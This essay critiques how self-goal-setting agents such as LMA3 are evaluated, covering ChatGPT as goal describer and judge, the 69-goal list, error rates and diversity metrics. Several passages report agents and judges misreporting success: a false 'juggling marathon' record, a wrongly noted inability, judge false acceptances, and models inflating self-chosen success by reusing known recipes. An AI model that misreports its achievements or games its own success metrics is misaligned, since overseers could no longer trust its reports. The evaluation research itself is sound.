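After each episode, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT reads a record of what happened and describes up to ten goals that the agent achieved, noting the step at which it achieved each one. It then checks these descriptions and decides whether the agent reached the goals it was aiming for.

After the first 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also proposes goals. It reads the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, then combines two to four of those goals into a more ambitious one. For example, it proposed rearranging an apple and a potato inside the cupboard, which it broke down into picking up each one and putting it away.

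The learning itself is simple. When the judge accepts a description, the agent stores the sequence of actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that description, it keeps the shorter one. To pursue a goal, it replays the stored actions. For an ambitious goal, it replays several sequences in a row and sometimes cuts the last one short. It then acts at random for the rest of the episode, favouring actions it has rarely tried.

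LMA3 therefore has goals in the strict sense, because each one combines a description with a way of checking success. Its goals can also cover a whole episode, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. ELLM's captioner couldn't have described such a sequence, because it only described single moments.

But replaying actions works only because the kitchen never changes. If someone moved the knife to a different drawer, the agent would open the wrong one. Colas and colleagues say that robust skills weren't their focus and that a fixed kitchen reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, which still cost about $240 per run. A high success rate is weaker evidence of skill here than in most games, because an agent that has done something once can repeat it perfectly from memory.

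### Where the 69 goals came from

Colas and colleagues made the list by pairing each type of action with each suitable object, such as slicing with ingredients and opening with containers, and then adding one recipe from the kitchen's cookbook. Many of the goals are close variants, so frying, grilling and roasting the yellow potato count as three goals. The list also includes "go to the kitchen", although the agent starts there.

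The LMA3 paper calls its listed goals "human-relevant", but it took them from the game's commands, not from people. The goal "open the trash can" shows how weak this sense of relevance can be. It describes an ordinary human action, but people open a trash can to throw something away and wouldn't usually consider opening it an accomplishment in itself. The list gives credit for opening it even if nothing goes in.

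The recipe is a better example of a skill people care about, because it ends with eating a meal. But it counts the same as the trash can goal. An agent that did everything on the list except the recipe would score 68 out of 69, or 98.6%.

Colas and colleagues acknowledge that no objective evaluation set exists for agents that choose their own goals. They present the list as a "minimal requirement", a test of whether the agent can master some of the goals people care about. That is a sensible use, since something would clearly be wrong with an agent that spent 10,000 episodes in a kitchen and never learned to slice a potato. A low score would therefore be more informative than a high one.

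They draw a stronger conclusion, writing that the results confirm that LMA3 can learn human-relevant goals "completely autonomously", without predefined goals or reward functions. The agent never received the list, but ChatGPT's prompts included examples from similar kitchens, and two versions of the describing prompt gave "open the trash can" as a sample answer. This probably made little difference to the score, since any agent that tries the commands will soon open the trash can, but it's another reason not to treat that goal as the agent's own discovery.

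### Doing something without having it as a goal

The researchers first tested LMA3 during training, using exact, hand-coded checks for the 69 goals. Most versions of the agent learned to reach a large fraction of them. They then used the same checks to search the agent's stored action sequences for any that achieved a listed goal. This raised LMA3's average score to 98% without any further play. An agent trained on the list, with the exact checks used to describe its achievements from the start, scored 100%.

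The search found things the agent had already done and gave them the right descriptions, without teaching it any new behaviour. Suppose the agent sliced a yellow potato and then fried it, but ChatGPT described only the frying. The agent would have a sequence in memory that slices a potato, but no goal of slicing one, so it couldn't pick out that sequence if someone asked it to slice a potato.

The score before the search is therefore better evidence about the agent's goals, and the 98% is better evidence about its behaviour. With most agents, it's hard to tell whether they would aim for something they can do, but with LMA3, researchers can check the agent's memory. The search can't show that the agent's goals match the list, though, because it adds the list's descriptions wherever the agent's were missing.

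Colas and colleagues say the gap arose because ChatGPT sometimes failed to describe the listed goals properly and focused on other things the agent had done. Differences in wording might also contribute. An agent that had stored "grab the cookbook" might not recognise a request to "pick up the cookbook", even though the goal is the same.

Keeping the shortest sequence could make mistakes worse. If ChatGPT mislabeled picking up the knife as slicing a potato, the wrong sequence would be shorter than a correct one and would replace it. Correct sequences found later couldn't replace the wrong one if they were longer.

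The 98% should also be compared with a random baseline, which Colas and colleagues don't provide. Over 10,000 episodes of 25 steps, the agent takes 250,000 actions, so it takes each of the 143 possible actions more than 1,700 times on average. Many of the listed goals take only a few actions in the right order, so an agent that played at random might also have achieved most of them at some point. The recipe is much harder, and only two of LMA3's five runs had completed it even after the search.

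The researchers also tested versions of LMA3 with parts removed: the "human tips", ChatGPT's proposed goals, and the instruction to reason step by step. The human tips replaced simple examples in the describing prompt, such as roasting an onion, with more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time. The table shows scores after the search.

| Version of the agent | Score on the 69 goals |
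|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Without human tips | 99% |
| Without human tips or proposed goals | 98% |
| Without human tips or step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Trained on the list | 100% |

### Nine thousand descriptions

These scores are nearly the same, even though the agents' own goals differed greatly in variety. The human tips increased the variety lastingly, and removing step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced it. ELLM's two-goal prompt similarly made a large change to the agent's goals but barely affected its score on the designer's list.

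The full version of LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Because many of them were near-repeats, Colas and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology called Hill's numbers. They treated the first word of each goal, usually a verb, as its species, so "cut the apple" and "cut the parsley" belong to the same one. If *p_s* is the share of goals that belong to species *s*, then

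D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

When q = 0, this is the number of different verbs. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(−Σ *p_s* ln *p_s*), which also depends on how evenly the goals are spread across the verbs. An agent with 25 goals for each of four verbs scores 4 on both measures. If 70 of its 100 goals start with "cut" and ten each with "open", "hide" and "eat", it still scores 4 on the first but only about 2.6 on the second.

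They also used a version of the h-index, which usually measures researchers' publication records. An agent would score 20 if 20 verbs each began at least 20 of its goals. They also counted the goals discovered by only one run, and measured how far these were in meaning from the nearest goal found elsewhere. The full LMA3 discovered more of these unique goals than the reduced versions did, and its unique goals were more unusual on average.

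All these measures depend on how ChatGPT describes what happened. "Grab" and "pick up" count as different verbs, and a single verb can cover different behaviour, as Colas and colleagues point out. The human tips changed only the examples in the prompt for these descriptions, so some of the extra variety may come from more elaborate descriptions of the same behaviour. One tip turned cutting a potato into "find a knife and use it to cut a potato". The tips probably changed the agent's behaviour too, because it then pursued the goals that ChatGPT described.

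Some of the unlisted goals seem closer to what people want than most of the listed ones. LMA3 generated the goal "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer", which includes a reason for the action. Another goal was to use all three types of potato in a dish. Other goals were odd, such as packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher or putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter.

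The strangest goal is "waste food", which people mostly think of as something to avoid. It probably arose because ChatGPT describes what the agent has done, whether or not it was a good idea, and LMA3 stores that description as an achievement to repeat. The prompt asked for goals that were interesting, impressive, novel or creative, and didn't rule out goals that people would disapprove of.

ChatGPT's ambitious proposals were much less varied. Colas and colleagues write that all of them involved preparing a recipe, with different ingredients or properties such as being colourful, although one of their examples is rearranging the cupboard. They attribute the lack of variety to the small kitchen, which is reasonable, but the agent's other goals included ways to tidy it.

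Adding more goals isn't always an improvement. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) warned that a text game can have so many possible goals that an agent discovers only a fraction of them. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an agent learns about too many goals. Their agents explored the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game with simulated physics, and after each episode a program reported to them which goals they had reached.

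When the program reported only 14 goals related to boiling and freezing water, the basic agent scored about 72% on them. When it reported everything the agent had achieved, the agent discovered around 50,000 goals but scored zero on the 14. Most of the 50,000 were trivial, such as putting containers inside other containers, and they displaced the useful examples in the agent's practice. The researchers stopped this agent halfway through the usual training period, but the result still shows that an agent can discover a huge number of goals without learning to do what the researchers wanted.

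Another of their agents received the 14 goals plus 100 impossible ones, such as making a substance with a made-up name. It scored about 68%, not significantly different from the basic agent. Trying to reach nonsensical goals made it behave in varied ways, and it learned something useful from the program's feedback on the results. An agent can therefore do well on a list of sensible goals even if it spends most of its time pursuing nonsensical ones.

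### How often the judge was wrong

LMA3's score on the 69 goals comes from exact checks. The goals it invents, such as tidying the kitchen, have no such checks, so ChatGPT judges whether the agent achieved them. Colas and colleagues compared these judgments with human labels on 100 trajectories, of which 56 were successes and 44 were failures. ChatGPT missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes.

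As with MineDojo's judge, an accepted claim is less likely to be true when real successes are rare. Suppose ChatGPT judges 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. It accepts 182 of the true claims and 72 of the 800 false ones, so about 72% of the 254 claims it accepts are true. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of true claims.

| Claims that are real | Accepted claims that are true |
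|---|---|
| 56% (as in the test) | 93% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 5% | 35% |

The test included only 44 failures, so the rate of false acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If one claim in five is real, from 85% down to 52% of accepted claims would be true.

Probably well over one in five of the 9,000 descriptions are true, because ChatGPT had already judged from the record that these things happened. But the same model checked its own descriptions, so it may have repeated some of its mistakes. If 93% of the descriptions were true, about 650 would be false, and if 72% were true, about 2,500 would be. The share of false descriptions could be higher for ambitious goals, which the agent is less likely to reach.

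These errors also affect the test of how well LMA3 mastered its own goals. Colas and colleagues sampled 200 goals at a time, had the agent attempt them, and used ChatGPT to judge the results. An agent that failed every time would still appear to succeed at about 18 of the 200.

Newer agents sometimes notice such mistakes themselves. In the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues, one agent celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then realised that the cycles had been too short for the block to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. But another agent wrongly wrote in its notes that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them. When the researchers deleted this claim, the agent built significantly taller towers.

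### Asking people

To improve the evaluation, Colas and colleagues suggest having people rate how diverse, creative, abstract and complex an agent's skills are. They also suggest having people test agents interactively under a standard protocol to find out whether the skills matter to them, much as the earlier survey of autotelic agents had proposed. Unlike a fixed list, such a test would let people ask for what they want in their own words and say whether the result was what they meant. It would also quickly show how LMA3 performs when someone moves the knife.

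Later studies of agents that set their own goals have mostly used other measures. *MAGELLAN* (2025) presents an agent that predicts how fast it will improve at different goals, but gives it an initial set of goals expressed in language. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) studies agents that write their own tasks, and notes that the system prompt always constrains what they choose. Cloos and colleagues describe that study as qualitative.

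*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) scores agents that are each assigned a persona with its own values. It measures how well the agent's actions serve those values, whether an observer could infer the persona's preferences from the actions, and how many types of action the agent uses. The second measure helps distinguish an agent that acts on its values from one that satisfies them by chance. But a language model scores the first two, and the preferences belong to an invented persona, so a high score doesn't show that real people would care about the results.

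Cloos and colleagues came closer to testing what their agents had learned from free play. After thirteen agents had each spent 30 hours on the island, the researchers assigned them four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen agents that had never been there. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while the newcomers put 3.5. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, as did two of the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

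They also tested what caused the advantage. Building more than two of the five-block towers requires extra blocks, which an agent can make by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other three scores didn't change. This result is much stronger evidence of a usable skill than a stored description is. But the researchers chose the four goals, and no person interacted with the agents while they played.

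Measuring an agent's success at goals it chooses for itself would be a poor substitute for testing it on assigned goals. In the potion game studied by Molinaro and colleagues, people brewed the potion they had chosen in 40% of rounds, but averaged 64% on a surprise test covering all the potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people when choosing their own potions, but their success rates were significantly lower on the test. They had reused recipes they already knew, which raised their success rates while choosing but didn't teach them much.

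Human ratings can mislead too, depending on what people rate. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine a room full of everyday objects and invent tasks to pass the time. They gave GPT-4o the same assignment, and in one condition they also gave it each person's psychological profile. About 32% of people's tasks involved relaxation or household activities, compared with 3% to 5% of the model's. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's tasks included more than one player, compared with 24% to 29% of GPT-4o's. The model's tasks leaned heavily towards music, writing and other mental activities.

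Yet 75 raters who didn't know the source of each task found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel. The comparison slightly favoured the model, because it included every valid task people invented but only the first task GPT-4o produced for each profile. GPT-4o is also an old model, and nobody carried out the tasks. Even so, a goal can be more appealing to read about than the goals people choose for themselves. Raters scoring LMA3's goals for creativity might well prefer filling the dishwasher with potatoes to tidying up.

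An interactive test could avoid this problem by having people set goals before they see what the agent has invented. None of these studies did that with a self-directed agent.
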